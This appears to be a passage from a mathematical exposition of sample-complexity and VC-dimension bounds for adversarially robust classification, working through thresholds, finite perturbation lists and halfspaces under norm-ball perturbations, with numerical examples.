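Three facts about the robust loss went into the proof. It is 0 or 1, the examples are independent, and 2n examples show at most 2n + 1 patterns. The ball appeared only when we worked out where each loss flips. For any class and any perturbation sets, write G for the growth function of the robust loss class. The same four steps then give

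P(some classifier's gap exceeds e) ≤ 4 G(2n) exp(−ne²/8).

Georgia Tech's *A second look at the theory of generalization* states this inequality for ordinary classification, with the growth function of the class itself. The robust version follows from the same theorem, because Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971), in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*, proved it for events in general, and "this classifier fails somewhere in the perturbation set of the example" is an event. For training, this means that empirical risk minimisation works for any 0/1 loss whose loss class has finite VC dimension, as Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2025) state in *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance*.

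If D is finite, the Sauer-Shelah lemma bounds G(2n) by (5.44n/D)^D for 2n at least D, where 5.44 is twice Euler's number. With probability at least 1 − delta, every classifier in the class then has a gap of at most

√( 8 (D ln(5.44n/D) + ln(4/delta)) / n ).

This is one explicit version of T(D). At n = 10,000 and delta = 0.05 it equals 0.11 for D = 1, 0.27 for D = 10 and 0.71 for D = 100. Solving for the sample size, *From Approximation to Emergence* gives a constant times

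(D ln(1/e) + ln(1/delta)) / e²

examples as enough for a gap of at most e. The monograph states this for d and the clean loss, but the argument is the same with D and the robust loss. Cullina and colleagues have ln(D/e) in place of ln(1/e), because they use a cruder estimate in the last step.

For thresholds, T(d) and T(D) are equal at every radius, so the robust bound has the same complexity term as the clean bound and also covers robust error.

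The proof also assumes that "some classifier's gap exceeds e" is an event with a well-defined probability. This can fail with uncountably many classifiers, and the robust loss adds a maximum over a possibly uncountable ball. This is not a problem for thresholds, because the loss depends only on a flip point. Montasser assumes that the robust losses are measurable and that the class meets mild conditions, as most work in the field does. *Null Measurability at the Symmetrization Interface in VC Learning* (2026) studies the measurability condition at the ghost-sample step, with proofs checked by computer in Lean 4.

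### How the gap shrinks with the sample

Setting the bound for thresholds equal to delta and solving for e gives a gap of at most

√( 8 ln(4(2n + 1)/delta) / n ).

The table compares it, for delta = 0.05, with the gap that Hoeffding's inequality allows for one threshold chosen before seeing any data.

| Sample size n | All thresholds at once | One threshold fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.88 | 0.136 |
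| 10,000 | 0.107 | 0.0136 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.012 | 0.0014 |

These numbers hold at every radius. With 100 examples the uniform bound is close to useless, since no gap can exceed 1. Each hundredfold increase in the sample divides the fixed threshold's gap by exactly 10, because that gap shrinks as 1/√n, but it divides the uniform bound by only about 8.2 the first time and 8.7 the second. The difference comes from the logarithm of the number of patterns, which grows slowly with n.

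By this bound, about 11,500 examples are enough for a gap of at most 0.1 for all thresholds, and about 50,900 are enough for a gap of at most 0.05. For the single fixed threshold, 738 examples were enough for a gap of at most 0.05.

### The faster rate at zero robust training loss

When training finds a classifier with no robust errors on the sample, a much smaller bound applies. The reason is easiest to see for one classifier fixed in advance. If its robust risk is larger than e, each example exposes an error with probability more than e, so the probability that n examples expose none is at most

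(1 − e)^n ≤ exp(−ne).

The exponent contains e instead of e², so the smallest e that we can rule out shrinks like 1/n. *From Approximation to Emergence* explains that estimating a risk near one half to within e requires telling apart two coins with slightly different biases, while here we only need to rule out that a bad classifier makes no mistakes on the sample.

For an infinite class we need the ghost sample again. *Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization* (2024) carries out the argument with the same random swaps. Suppose some classifier has zero robust training loss and robust risk above e. If n is at least 8/e, the ghost sample exposes at least ne/2 errors of that classifier with probability at least one half. Now hold the 2n examples fixed and toss the coins. All of the errors, at least ne/2 of them, must land in the ghost sample. No pair can contain two errors, since one of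 them would end up in the real sample, so each error belongs to a different pair and each of those coins must fall the right way. The probability is at most 2^(−ne/2). With the union bound over patterns and the factor 2 from the ghost sample,

P(some classifier has zero robust training loss and robust risk above e) ≤ 2 G(2n) 2^(−ne/2).

For thresholds with delta = 0.05, this gives a robust risk of at most 0.26 at n = 100, about 0.004 at n = 10,000 and about 0.00005 at n = 1,000,000. At n = 10,000 the general bound gives 0.107, which is 27 times larger. In terms of D, a constant times (D ln(1/e) + ln(1/delta)) / e examples are enough, so for small e the general bound requires more examples by a factor of roughly 1/e.

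The radius can determine whether the faster rate is available. In the earlier example with negatives up to 0.4 and positives from 0.6, some threshold has zero robust risk at r = 0.1, and robust ERM gets the 1/n rate. At r = 0.2 every threshold has robust risk of at least 0.25, so for large samples only the 1/√n bound applies.

For thresholds, a direct argument gives a tighter bound. Suppose the threshold s has zero robust risk. A threshold t to the right of s errs only on positive examples whose flip points lie between s and t. If t has robust risk above e but no training errors, then no training example falls in a region next to s that has probability at least e. The same holds on the left. The probability that the sample misses either region is at most 2 exp(−ne), so at n = 10,000 the robust risk is at most 0.00037 with probability at least 95%. The general proof gives a bound ten times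 looser here because it accounts for 20,001 patterns, while the direct argument only needs to consider two regions.

### Removing the logarithm with chaining

Neighbouring thresholds have patterns that differ in a single example, so if one has a small gap, the other does too. A union bound over all 2n + 1 patterns does not use this fact, but chaining does. It approximates each pattern by a member of a coarse list, then by members of successively finer lists, and applies the union bound to the small differences between successive approximations.

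For thresholds, sort the flip points and keep only 2 evenly spaced thresholds, then 4, then 8. At level j there are 2^j thresholds, so the union bound contributes a factor of about √j. A move from one level to the next changes the losses of only about a fraction 2^(−j) of the examples, so the random fluctuation in that move is of order √(2^(−j)/n). The total is therefore of order

(1/√n) × (√(1/2) + √(2/4) + √(3/8) + √(4/16) + …).

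The sum in brackets stays below 4.2 however many levels we add, so the logarithm of n disappears. For a general class, a bound on the number of patterns needed to approximate all the others replaces the sorted flip points. This gives the sample size already quoted from Montasser's thesis, a constant times (D + ln(1/delta)) / e². The general tool is Dudley's entropy integral, and *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (2025) provides a computer-checked proof of the resulting generalisation bound.

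Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, quote a chaining estimate for VC classes with an explicit constant of 60. The ghost-sample argument turns this estimate into a bound of 60 √(D/n) on the average of the largest gap. For D = 1 and n = 10,000 that is 0.6, while the union bound gives 0.107 even with its logarithm. With this constant, chaining would give the smaller bound only once ln(5.44n/D) reached about 450, which would take a physically impossible sample size, so chaining is useful here for showing the correct rate.

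For thresholds we can also get a sharp constant. If all examples are positive, the robust training loss at t is the fraction of flip points below t, and the largest gap is the largest distance between the empirical distribution function and the true one. Aryeh Dvoretzky, Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz bounded that distance in 1956, and Pascal Massart found the best constant in 1990. The probability of a distance above e is at most 2 exp(−2ne²), the same bound as for one threshold fixed in advance. With both labels, we can apply the inequality to the positive and negative errors separately and add the two. The resulting bound has no logarithm of n, and it limits the gap to 0.030 at n = 10,000 and 0.003 at n = 1,000,000. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.05 takes about 3,500 examples instead of 50,900.

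### Lower bounds

No learner can improve on the 1/√n rate when the labels are noisy. The standard proof reduces learning to guessing the bias of a coin. The robust version for thresholds fixes a point c, puts every positive example at c + r and every negative example at c − r, and makes each example positive with probability slightly above or below one half. The threshold c has clean risk 0, but the balls around c + r and c − r both contain c. Any classifier, whether a threshold or a majority vote, therefore has robust loss 1 on every example whose label differs from the one it gives c. The best a learner can do is give c the label of the more common class, which it has to infer from n coin tosses.

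Kontorovich and Pinelis (2016), in *Exact Lower Bounds for the Agnostic Probably-Approximately-Correct (PAC) Machine Learning Model*, calculated how hard this is. If the probabilities of the two classes differ by b, a learner that guesses the wrong class has a risk b above the best. When b is much larger than 1/√n, the majority in the sample is almost always right, and when b is much smaller, a wrong guess adds little risk. The worst case is b = 0.75/√n, where the majority is wrong about 23% of the time. The average excess over the best risk is then 0.17/√n, or 0.0017 at n = 10,000. For a class of VC dimension d, the same construction uses d shattered points, each with its own label probabilities and about n/d examples, and the excess becomes 0.17 √(d/n) when n is large compared with d.

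Kontorovich and Pinelis also show that, when n is at least 12.8d, for every learner there is some distribution on which its excess is more than √(d/(320n)) with probability at least 0.238. An earlier proof had 1/64 in place of 0.238. These results are for the ordinary loss, but for thresholds, shifting the examples by r extends them to the robust loss at every radius.

When some classifier has zero risk, the worst-case average risk cannot shrink faster than order 1/n. Suppose a class shatters d ≥ 2 points, d − 1 of them have probability 1/n each, the remaining point has the rest of the probability, and fair coin tosses determine the labels. A sample of size n misses each rare point with probability about 0.37, and the learner mislabels an unseen point half the time. The average risk is therefore about 0.18(d − 1)/n.

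Mathiasen and colleagues combine the two limits into one, which they trace to Luc Devroye, László Györfi and Gábor Lugosi. Write B for the lowest risk in the class. For every learner there are a class of VC dimension d and a distribution on which, with probability at least delta, the learner's excess is at least a constant times

√( B (d + ln(1/delta)) / n ) + (d + ln(1/delta)) / n.

At B = 0 only the 1/n term remains, and for B near one half the 1/√n term dominates. The known bounds for empirical risk minimisation are close to the lower bound, but have an extra factor of √ln(1/B) in the first term and ln(n/d) in the second. Mathiasen and colleagues give the first learner that matches the lower bound for every B, though only for the ordinary loss. Its constant is 2 × 10^8, so the guarantee is vacuous for fewer than about a billion examples.

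All of these limits involve d, while the upper bounds for robust training involve D. For robust ERM, the lower bound also depends on D. Suppose that the robust loss class shatters D labelled examples, and let the distribution pick one of them uniformly at random. A sample of D/2 examples covers at most half of them. Because the class produces every pattern of robust losses, it contains a classifier with robust loss 0 on everything in the sample and 1 on everything else, as well as a classifier with robust loss 0 on all D examples. Both have zero robust training loss, so robust ERM may return the first, whose robust risk is at least one half. Robust ERM therefore needs more than D/2 examples in the worst case, and if D is infinite, no sample size is enough to guarantee success. The argument applies only to learners that may return any classifier with the lowest robust training loss, and majority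 votes can avoid this limit.

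## A finite list of perturbations for each input

The robust VC dimension D can be far larger than the ordinary VC dimension d. But if the adversary chooses from a list of at most k replacements for each input, D is at most a constant times d log k.

Short lists occur in practice. *Learning and inference in the presence of corrupted inputs* (Feige, Mansour and Schapire, 2015) gives the example of a manager who rounds an employee's working hours up or down before a program decides who deserves a bonus. A program that reads medical scans may have to handle 49 shifts, of up to three pixels in each direction, combined with 21 small rotations, which makes 49 × 21 = 1,029 versions of each scan. The replacements need not lie close to the original input, because the proof uses only their number.

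### Counting labels on the enlarged sample

Take m labelled examples on which the class produces all 2^m patterns of robust losses, and replace each example by its whole list. The enlarged sample has at most mk inputs. A classifier's labels on these inputs, together with the true labels, determine its robust loss on every example. Classifiers that agree on the enlarged sample therefore have the same robust losses, so there are at most as many loss patterns as label patterns. By the Sauer-Shelah lemma, the class produces at most (2.718mk/d)^d label patterns on mk inputs. Hence

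2^m ≤ (2.718mk/d)^d, or equivalently m ≤ d log₂(2.718mk/d).

The lemma requires mk to be at least d, but there is nothing to prove if m is below d. The left side of the second inequality grows linearly in m and the right side only logarithmically, so the inequality fails once m is large enough. D is at most the largest m for which it holds.

For d = 10 and k = 1,000, the right side is 153.4 at m = 153 and 153.5 at m = 154, so the inequality fails at m = 154 and D is at most 153. Replacing the formula with the exact subset count from the proof of the lemma lowers this bound to 150. Linear classifiers on nine measurements of a scan have d = 10, so their robust VC dimension against the thousand or so shifted and rotated versions is at most about 15 times their ordinary VC dimension.

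For a general formula, write u for m/d. The inequality becomes u ≤ log₂ k + log₂ u + 1.45, and log₂ u is never more than u/2 + 0.09. Substituting and solving gives

D ≤ d (2 log₂ k + 3.1).

Ashtiani and colleagues state the result as D ≤ d log k, with no constant. As written, this fails at k = 1, where log k is 0 but D equals d.

Some papers have log(dk) in place of log k. The extra d comes from a cruder estimate of the number of label patterns, (mk)^d, which omits the division by d. Solving 2^m ≤ (mk)^d gives a bound of order d log(dk). In the example, the bound is 174 instead of 153. The difference is larger when d is much bigger than k. With d = 1,000,000 and k = 2, log₂ k is 1 and log₂(dk) is about 21.

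The argument also covers less strict losses. If an example counts as failed only when the classifier mislabels more than a tenth of its list, the labels on the enlarged sample still determine the loss, and the same bound on the VC dimension follows.

### What the list costs in examples

The count above limits the growth function in the uniform bound, G(2n), to (5.44nk/d)^d, so with probability at least 1 − delta every classifier's robust training loss and robust risk differ by at most

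√( 8 (d ln(5.44nk/d) + ln(4/delta)) / n ).

Allowing a list of k perturbations for each input changes the bound only by adding ln k to the logarithm. For d = 10, delta = 0.05 and a gap of at most 0.1, the formula gives a sample size of about 90,000 without an adversary and about 149,000 with k = 1,000, which is less than twice as many.

Substituting D = 153 into the general formula would instead give a sample size of 1.3 million. That formula must hold for any loss class of VC dimension 153, and the number of patterns in such a class may grow like n^153, whereas here it grows only like n^10.

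The faster rate at zero robust training loss changes in the same way. With d = 10 and 10,000 examples, a classifier that makes no robust errors on the sample has robust risk at most 0.026 without an adversary and at most 0.046 with k = 1,000.

### From k log k to log k

The first bounds for finite lists required far more data, partly because they covered a different kind of learner. Feige and colleagues treat learning as a game in which the learner chooses a mixture and the adversary chooses a replacement for every example. A mixture is a weighted set of classifiers from which the learner draws one at random for each prediction. Its loss on an example is the largest total weight of classifiers that err on any single replacement. Suppose a list has three entries and each of three classifiers errs on a different one. Each classifier alone has robust loss 1, but an equal mixture of the three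 has loss 1/3.

To find a good mixture, their algorithm puts a weight on every replacement of every training example. In each round it runs ordinary ERM on the weighted replacements, then raises the weights of those that the resulting classifier mislabels. The average of the classifiers from all rounds is close to the best mixture on the sample. The algorithm needs only ordinary ERM, which is easier than robust ERM. The guarantee requires 4n ln k / e² rounds, which is about 11 million for n = 1,000 examples, k = 1,000 and e = 0.05.

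For a finite class of M classifiers, Feige and colleagues prove that ln(M/delta) / e⁴ examples are enough for the sample loss of mixtures of the classifiers to be within e of their true loss. There are infinitely many mixtures, so a union bound is taken over averages of N classifiers, which approximate any mixture if N is of order 1/e². There are at most M^N such averages, so the logarithm in the union bound is N ln M, which is of order ln(M) / e². Hoeffding's inequality divides this by e² again, which gives the fourth power.

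Single classifiers from a finite class have a much smaller sample bound than averages of classifiers, because the union bound for M classifiers applies to their robust losses however long the lists are. At e = delta = 0.05, 3,501 examples are enough for a class of a million classifiers, while the bound for averages is about 2.7 million.

Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour (2019), in *Improved Generalization Bounds for Robust Learning*, extended the analysis to infinite classes and reduced the fourth power to a square. Their sample size is of order

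(d k log k + ln(1/delta)) / e²,

and it covers robust ERM as well as mixtures. The factor k comes from the way they count. They consider the first replacements of all m examples, then the second replacements, and so on, and bound the label patterns for each of the k positions separately by (2.718m/d)^d. Multiplying the k bounds gives (2.718m/d)^(dk).

This product overcounts because it allows a different classifier for each position. One classifier labels all the positions, and most combinations of patterns never occur together. Counting the labellings of all mk inputs at once moves k from the exponent into the base. Setting each count equal to 2^m and solving for m gives a bound on D, and the bound from the separate count is exactly k times the bound from the joint count. The table gives the figures for d = 10, and its last column uses the formula for the gap with delta = 0.05.

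| List length k | Bound on D, separate counts | Bound on D, joint count | Gap at n = 10,000, joint count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 771 | 77 | 0.30 |
| 1,000 | about 153,000 | 153 | 0.36 |
| 1,000,000 | about 261 million | 260 | 0.43 |

Without an adversary the gap is 0.27.

Ashtiani and colleagues credit the d log k bound to the journal version, *Improved Generalization Bounds for Adversarially Robust Learning* (Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour, 2022). The sample size in its abstract is still linear in k, of order (kd log^(3/2+a)(kd) + ln(1/delta)) / e² for any a > 0, because it covers the mixtures of classifiers that the game-playing algorithm returns. The joint count does not apply directly to these mixtures, since a mixture's loss depends on its weights and on the label patterns of many classifiers.

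Between the two versions, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, found an improper learner whose sample size grows with k only as log k times a power of log log k. They left open whether robust ERM or any other proper learner could come close to that. The joint count shows that robust ERM can, because it makes D, and therefore the sample size robust ERM needs, grow only as log k.

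### How much of the logarithm is necessary

Proper learners cannot always avoid the factor log k. Montasser and colleagues show this with classes of VC dimension one in which each classifier errs only on perturbations that no other classifier in the class mislabels. The list for each input then needs a separate entry for every classifier that fails on that input, so the lists grow exponentially with the number of training examples for which the lower bound holds. With lists of 1,002 entries, for every proper learner that sees five examples, there is a distribution on which its robust risk exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7, although some classifier in the class has robust risk zero. Extending the construction to ten examples takes lists of about ten million entries.

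The same idea shows that the upper bound on D is nearly tight. A class of VC dimension one can have D = 10 with lists of 513 entries, and the joint count gives an upper bound of 13 for k = 1,000. If we place ten such classes on ten separate regions of the input space and let a classifier choose independently on each region, the combined class has d = 10 and D of at least 100. The upper bound for d = 10 and k = 1,000 is 150, so it is at most one and a half times too large for the worst class. However, a learner that returns a majority vote can succeed with a sample size that does not depend on k.

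### Digital images

Every digital image has a finite list of possible alterations. Suppose that each colour channel of each pixel holds a whole number from 0 to 255, and that the adversary may change it by at most 8, which is a radius of 8/255 on the scale from 0 to 1 and the usual choice for CIFAR-10. Each channel then has at most 17 possible values. A 32 by 32 colour image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 channels, so

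k ≤ 17^3,072, and log₂ k is about 12,557.

k has about 3,780 digits, but the bound depends only on its logarithm and gives D ≤ 12,572 d. D is therefore finite for every class of finite VC dimension on such images.

The guarantee is still useless at realistic sample sizes. For the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, the formula gives a gap of 1.18 even when d = 1, although no gap can exceed 1. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.1 would require about seven million images for d = 1. Halfspaces on these images have d = 3,073, so the bound allows D to be as large as 38.6 million, and guaranteeing the same gap would require about 21 billion images.

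*On the generalization analysis of adversarial learning* objects to the finite-list bound because the VC dimension can be very large and the set of perturbations must be finite. Eight-bit images do have a finite set of perturbations, but the bound is still not useful for them, and the figure for d = 1 shows that the list alone is enough to cause this.

Weakening the adversary barely helps. If each channel may change by only 1 instead of 8, it has three possible values, and log₂ k falls from 12,557 to 4,869. Since log₂ k is proportional to the number of channels, it grows with image size, reaching about 615,000 for a 224 by 224 colour image at radius 8/255.

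For halfspaces, counting the classifiers gives a better bound than counting the perturbations. If a computer stores each of the 3,073 weights in 32 bits, the class has at most 2^98,336 members, and the union bound over a finite class gives a gap of at most 0.1 with 3.4 million images. That is far more images than CIFAR-10 has, but about 6,000 times fewer than the list of perturbations requires. The bound also holds for every perturbation radius.

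### Why a grid cannot stand in for a ball

With real-valued inputs, the ball around an input contains infinitely many points. The finite-list bound can still be applied to the points of a fine grid over the ball, but it then covers only those points. A finer grid increases the bound only slightly, since halving the spacing in p dimensions multiplies k by about 2^p and so adds about p to log₂ k.

A classifier can be right at every grid point and wrong in between. Suppose the input is 2 with label 0, the radius is 0.5, and a grid with spacing 0.1 covers the ball from 1.5 to 2.5. The interval classifier that answers 1 only from 2.02 to 2.08 is right at all eleven grid points, so its loss on the grid is 0, but its robust loss on the ball is 1. With any finer grid, a shorter interval still fits between the points. The finite-list theorem holds for the grid, but it bounds the risk only against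 an adversary restricted to grid points.

If a classifier fails somewhere in the ball, checking one well-chosen point is enough to detect the failure. But the learner has to fix the list before choosing the classifier, and an infinite class may need infinitely many such points. In the classes that Montasser and colleagues build, the errors are isolated points that can lie anywhere in the ball, so we can place them all off any given grid. Every classifier then has zero loss on the grid, while D for the full ball is as large as we like.

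A loss that changes gradually does not have this problem. If the loss changes by at most L times the distance moved, and every point of the ball is within distance d of a grid point, then the largest loss over the ball exceeds the largest loss over the grid by at most Ld, which is negligible for a fine enough grid. No such L exists for the 0/1 loss, because it jumps from 0 to 1 at the decision boundary.

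Restricting the class can also make a grid valid. Suppose that every interval in the class has length at least 0.1, and that the grid has spacing 0.1 and includes both endpoints of the ball. An interval that meets the ball either contains one of the ball's endpoints or lies inside the ball, so it contains a grid point. The grid loss therefore equals the robust loss on every example with label 0. On an example with label 1, the two endpoints are enough, because an interval that contains both contains the whole ball.

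*Robust Empirical Risk Minimization with Tolerance* (Bhattacharjee, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar condition in several dimensions, called regularity, which requires every input to lie in some ball on which the classifier gives a single label. This rules out isolated errors, but the ball of wrong labels may extend outside the perturbation set. The grid therefore has to extend slightly beyond the perturbation set, and the guarantee compares the learner with the best classifier at a slightly larger radius.

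For some classes, a finite list replaces the ball exactly. On the line, a threshold's robust loss depends only on the two ends of the ball, so k = 2. The joint count then gives 2^m ≤ 2m + 1, so D ≤ 2, while the true value is 1. For halfspaces, when the radius limits the change in each coordinate separately, the ball is a box, and its corners are enough because a linear score takes its lowest and highest values over a box at corners. But a box in p dimensions has 2^p corners, so log₂ k = p, and for 32 by 32 colour images the bound on D is about 9.5 million.

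## Halfspaces with inputs moved inside a norm ball

A halfspace classifier with weights a and offset b labels an input x positive when a·x − b is above zero and negative when it is below, where a·x is the sum of the input's p measurements, each multiplied by its weight. Counting the corners of a box gave a bound of 9.5 million on the robust VC dimension D of halfspaces on 32 by 32 colour images. The exact value is 3,073, the same as the ordinary VC dimension d, because moving inputs anywhere in a norm ball has the same effect on a halfspace as shifting its boundary by a fixed distance, which does not increase the VC dimension.

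### The adversary's best move

If we write the labels as +1 and −1, the product y(a·x − b) is positive exactly when the halfspace labels x correctly. Points on the boundary itself count as errors. The adversary adds a vector z of norm at most r to the input, which changes the product to

y(a·x − b) + y(a·z).

Only the last term depends on z, so the adversary makes it as low as possible. The dual norm of a, written ‖a‖*, is the largest value of a·z over all z of norm at most 1. Within a ball of radius r, the lowest value of y(a·z) is therefore −r‖a‖*, and the halfspace makes a robust error on (x, y) exactly when

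y(a·x − b) ≤ r‖a‖*.

Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020), in *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks*, use the same formula for all lp norms, with b = 0.

The dual norm depends on the norm that limits the adversary's changes. Under the l2 norm, the best z points in the direction of a, and the dual norm is the Euclidean length of a. The l-infinity norm limits the change in each coordinate separately, so the adversary moves every coordinate by the full amount in the harmful direction, and the dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights. The l1 norm limits the total change over all coordinates, so the adversary puts all of it on the coordinate with the largest absolute weight, and the dual norm is that absolute weight.

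Take the weights (3, 4), the offset 5 and the positive example (3, 1), which has a score of 9 + 4 − 5 = 8:

| Norm that limits the adversary | Dual norm of (3, 4) | Distance from the example to the boundary | Robust error at r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | 4 | 2 | no |
| l2 | 5 | 1.6 | no |
| l-infinity | 7 | 1.14 | yes |

The distance from x to the boundary is the absolute value of the score divided by the dual norm of the weights. The signed distance is the same number, with a minus sign if the halfspace mislabels x. A robust error occurs when the signed distance is at most r. For the image with 10,000 weights of +1 or −1 and a score of 60, the l-infinity distance was 0.006. The dual norm for l2 is 100, so the l2 distance is 0.6. The same attack achieves both distances, since a change of 0.006 in each of the 10,000 pixels has Euclidean length 0.6.

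*Nearly Tight Bounds for Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with a Margin* (2019) defines the margin error rate as the probability that y(a·x) is at most a given margin. When the weight vector a has Euclidean length 1, this is the robust risk at an l2 radius equal to the margin.

### The robust VC dimension is p + 1

For a halfspace, the inputs whose balls contain both labels form a strip of width 2r centred on the boundary. The corrupted classifier of Cullina and colleagues is always wrong on this strip. They prove that D = p + 1 for every lp norm and every radius.

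The proof starts by rescaling. Multiplying a and b by the same positive number changes no label and no distance, so we can assume that ‖a‖* = 1. The signed distance of the i-th example is then

s_i = y_i(a·x_i − b),

and the robust loss is 1 when s_i ≤ r. For fixed examples, s_i is a linear function of the p weights and the offset. As the halfspace varies, the list (s_1, …, s_n) therefore stays inside a linear subspace of dimension at most p + 1. (Constant classifiers fit in too, with a = 0 and an offset larger than r in size.)

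Now take n = p + 2 examples. The subspace cannot fill the whole (p + 2)-dimensional space, so some list of numbers w, not all zero, is perpendicular to it:

w_1 s_1 + … + w_n s_n = 0 for every halfspace.

If the numbers in w add up to less than zero, we flip all their signs. Their sum is then at least zero, and at least one of them is positive. Consider the loss pattern with loss 0 wherever w_i is positive and loss 1 everywhere else. A halfspace with this pattern would have s_i − r above zero where w_i is positive, and at or below zero elsewhere. Every product w_i(s_i − r) would be at least zero and one or more would be positive, so the products would have a positive sum. But the sum is

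0 − r(w_1 + … + w_n),

which is at most zero. No halfspace produces this pattern, so the class cannot shatter p + 2 examples.

For p = 1, take positive examples at 0, 1 and 3. The list w = (2, −3, 1) works, because 2s_1 − 3s_2 + s_3 = 0 for every weight and offset. The missing pattern is a robust error at 1 and none at 0 or 3. It cannot occur because if 0 and 3 are both on the positive side of a halfspace's boundary and more than r from it, then so is 1.

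The radius r appears in the proof only through the term −r(w_1 + … + w_n), and the proof requires only that r ≥ 0. When r = 0, this is the classical proof.

Positive examples are enough to show that D is at least p + 1. On a positive example, the robust loss is 0 when a·x − b > r, or equivalently a·x − (b + r) > 0. The loss patterns on positive examples are therefore the label patterns of ordinary halfspaces with the offset moved by r, and ordinary halfspaces shatter p + 1 points.

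A small change to the argument lets the user choose the radius after seeing the data. If r may vary along with a and b, the lists (s_1 − r, …, s_n − r) lie in a subspace of dimension at most p + 2. The class of robust losses at all radii therefore has VC dimension at most p + 2, which is one more than the bound for a fixed radius.

### Perturbation sets that contain a line

The theorem also covers an adversary that may add any z from a closed convex set, possibly unbounded, that contains −z whenever it contains z. If the largest linear subspace inside the set has dimension m, then D = p + 1 − m.

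Suppose a lender scores applicants on ten measurements, and an applicant can enter any value for three of them. A halfspace that gives any of those three a nonzero weight has robust loss 1 on every example, since the applicant can push the score as far as needed in either direction. The useful halfspaces ignore the three fields, which leaves seven measurements and D = 8 instead of 11. The stronger adversary reduces the number of examples needed for learning, but the best remaining classifier may be poor. If the applicant can forge all ten fields, only the two constant classifiers are useful, and D = 1.

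Cullina and colleagues give a second proof, which works for any rule about points on the boundary. Any p + 2 points can be split into two groups whose convex hulls share a point. For a suitable loss pattern, they perturb the points so that the two hulls still share a point, which a halfspace with that pattern would have to label both positive and negative. Both proofs rely on the adversary having the same convex set of moves at every input. With irregular sets that differ from input to input, D can be infinite even for halfspaces in the plane.

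A less exact method carries over to other classes. In *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations*, Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2020) use a split similar to the one between clean and boundary risk. The error region contains the mislabelled examples, and the margin area contains the inputs for which some permitted substitute gets a different label. If the error regions have VC dimension d and the margin areas have VC dimension m, then D is at most of order (d + m) log(d + m), and robust ERM works. For a halfspace, the margin area is the strip, and both dimensions are finite for every lp ball. The resulting bound is weaker than p + 1 by constant and logarithmic factors.

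### The bound in numbers

With p = 10 measurements, D is 11. Put that into the formula for the gap between robust training loss and robust risk, with n = 100,000 and delta = 0.05:

√( 8 (11 ln(5.44 × 100,000 / 11) + ln 80) / 100,000 ) = √( 8 × 123.3 / 100,000 ) ≈ 0.10.

With 10,000 examples the gap is at most 0.28, and with a million it is at most 0.034. These bounds are the same whether the radius is 0.001 or 1,000. Letting the user pick the radius afterwards replaces 11 with 12 in the bound, which raises it from 0.099 to 0.103 for 100,000 examples. If the halfspace makes no robust errors on those 100,000 training examples, the faster rate applies and the halfspace's robust risk is at most 0.0035.

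For the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 and a halfspace on all 3,072 channels, the formula gives a bound of 1.5, which is useless. A bound of 0.1 would take about 26 million images. That is far fewer than the 21 billion that the list of perturbations required, but more than the 3.4 million that came from counting halfspaces with 32-bit weights, because the formula's generality comes with a large constant.

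### What the radius does change

For a fixed halfspace, the robust training loss at radius r is the fraction of examples whose signed distance is at most r, so computing these distances once and sorting them gives the loss at every radius. Suppose the signed distances of five examples are −0.3, 0.1, 0.4, 0.9 and 1.6. The clean training loss is 1/5, and the robust training loss is 2/5 at r = 0.2, 3/5 at r = 0.5, 4/5 at r = 1 and 1 at r = 2. The complexity term does not depend on r, so the bound on the robust risk rises with r by the same amount as the training loss.

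D also describes the worst-case distribution, and a particular distribution may behave differently. For example, with two Gaussian clouds in p dimensions, robust learning can need on the order of √p examples where ordinary learning needs a constant number. This is compatible with the theorem because √p is less than p + 1.

A second effect of the radius appears when the data are bounded. Cullina and colleagues prove their lower bound on D with p + 1 points placed so far apart that halfspaces can give each whole ball either label, in every combination. If all inputs must lie within distance R of some centre, there may be no room for so many. Ivanov, Jung and Naszódi (2026), in *The VC dimension of partial concept classes via Radon's theorem*, give a short proof of a limit that goes back to Vapnik. In the l2 norm, the number of points whose balls halfspaces can label in every way is at most

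2R²/r² + 2,

in any number of dimensions.

To see why, suppose that halfspaces can do this for 2m points. Group the points into m pairs, and in each pair toss a coin to decide which point gets the sign +1 and which gets −1. Add up the points with their signs. Each pair contributes a vector of length at most 2R with a random sign, so the mean squared length of the total is at most 4R²m, and for some outcome of the tosses the length is at most 2R√m. By assumption, some halfspace with weight vector a of length 1 puts the points with sign +1 on its positive side and the others on its negative side, all more than r from the boundary. The sum of its scores, taken with the same signs, therefore exceeds 2mr. The offset cancels in this sum because there are equally many of each sign, so the sum equals a·(the signed total of the points), which is at most the length of that total. Hence 2mr < 2R√m,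 which gives m < R²/r².

With R = 1 and r = 0.1 the limit is 202, while p + 1 could be a million. The limit can also be larger than p + 1. Every 32 by 32 colour image lies within 27.7 of the uniform mid-grey image, so at a radius of 0.5, a common choice for l2 attacks on CIFAR-10, the limit is 6,146, while p + 1 is 3,073.

This count is a version of the fat-shattering dimension at scale r. A set of real-valued functions fat-shatters some points at scale r if, for every way of labelling the points "above" or "below", some function is at least r above or below a reference value at each point, matching its label. In *Margin in Abstract Spaces* (2026), each point can have its own reference value, whereas for halfspaces all the points share the offset b. Equivalently, the classifier can be left undefined inside the strip, which makes it a "partial concept". For halfspaces through the origin and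 inputs on the unit sphere, *Tight list replicability bounds via a novel sphere covering theorem* (2026) gives the bound 1/margin², without the factor of 2.

### Why D stays at p + 1 on bounded data

The number of balls that halfspaces can label in every way falls as the radius grows, but D does not, because of examples inside the strip. Such an example has robust loss 1, so it still contributes to a loss pattern, but the halfspace does not give the whole ball around it a single label.

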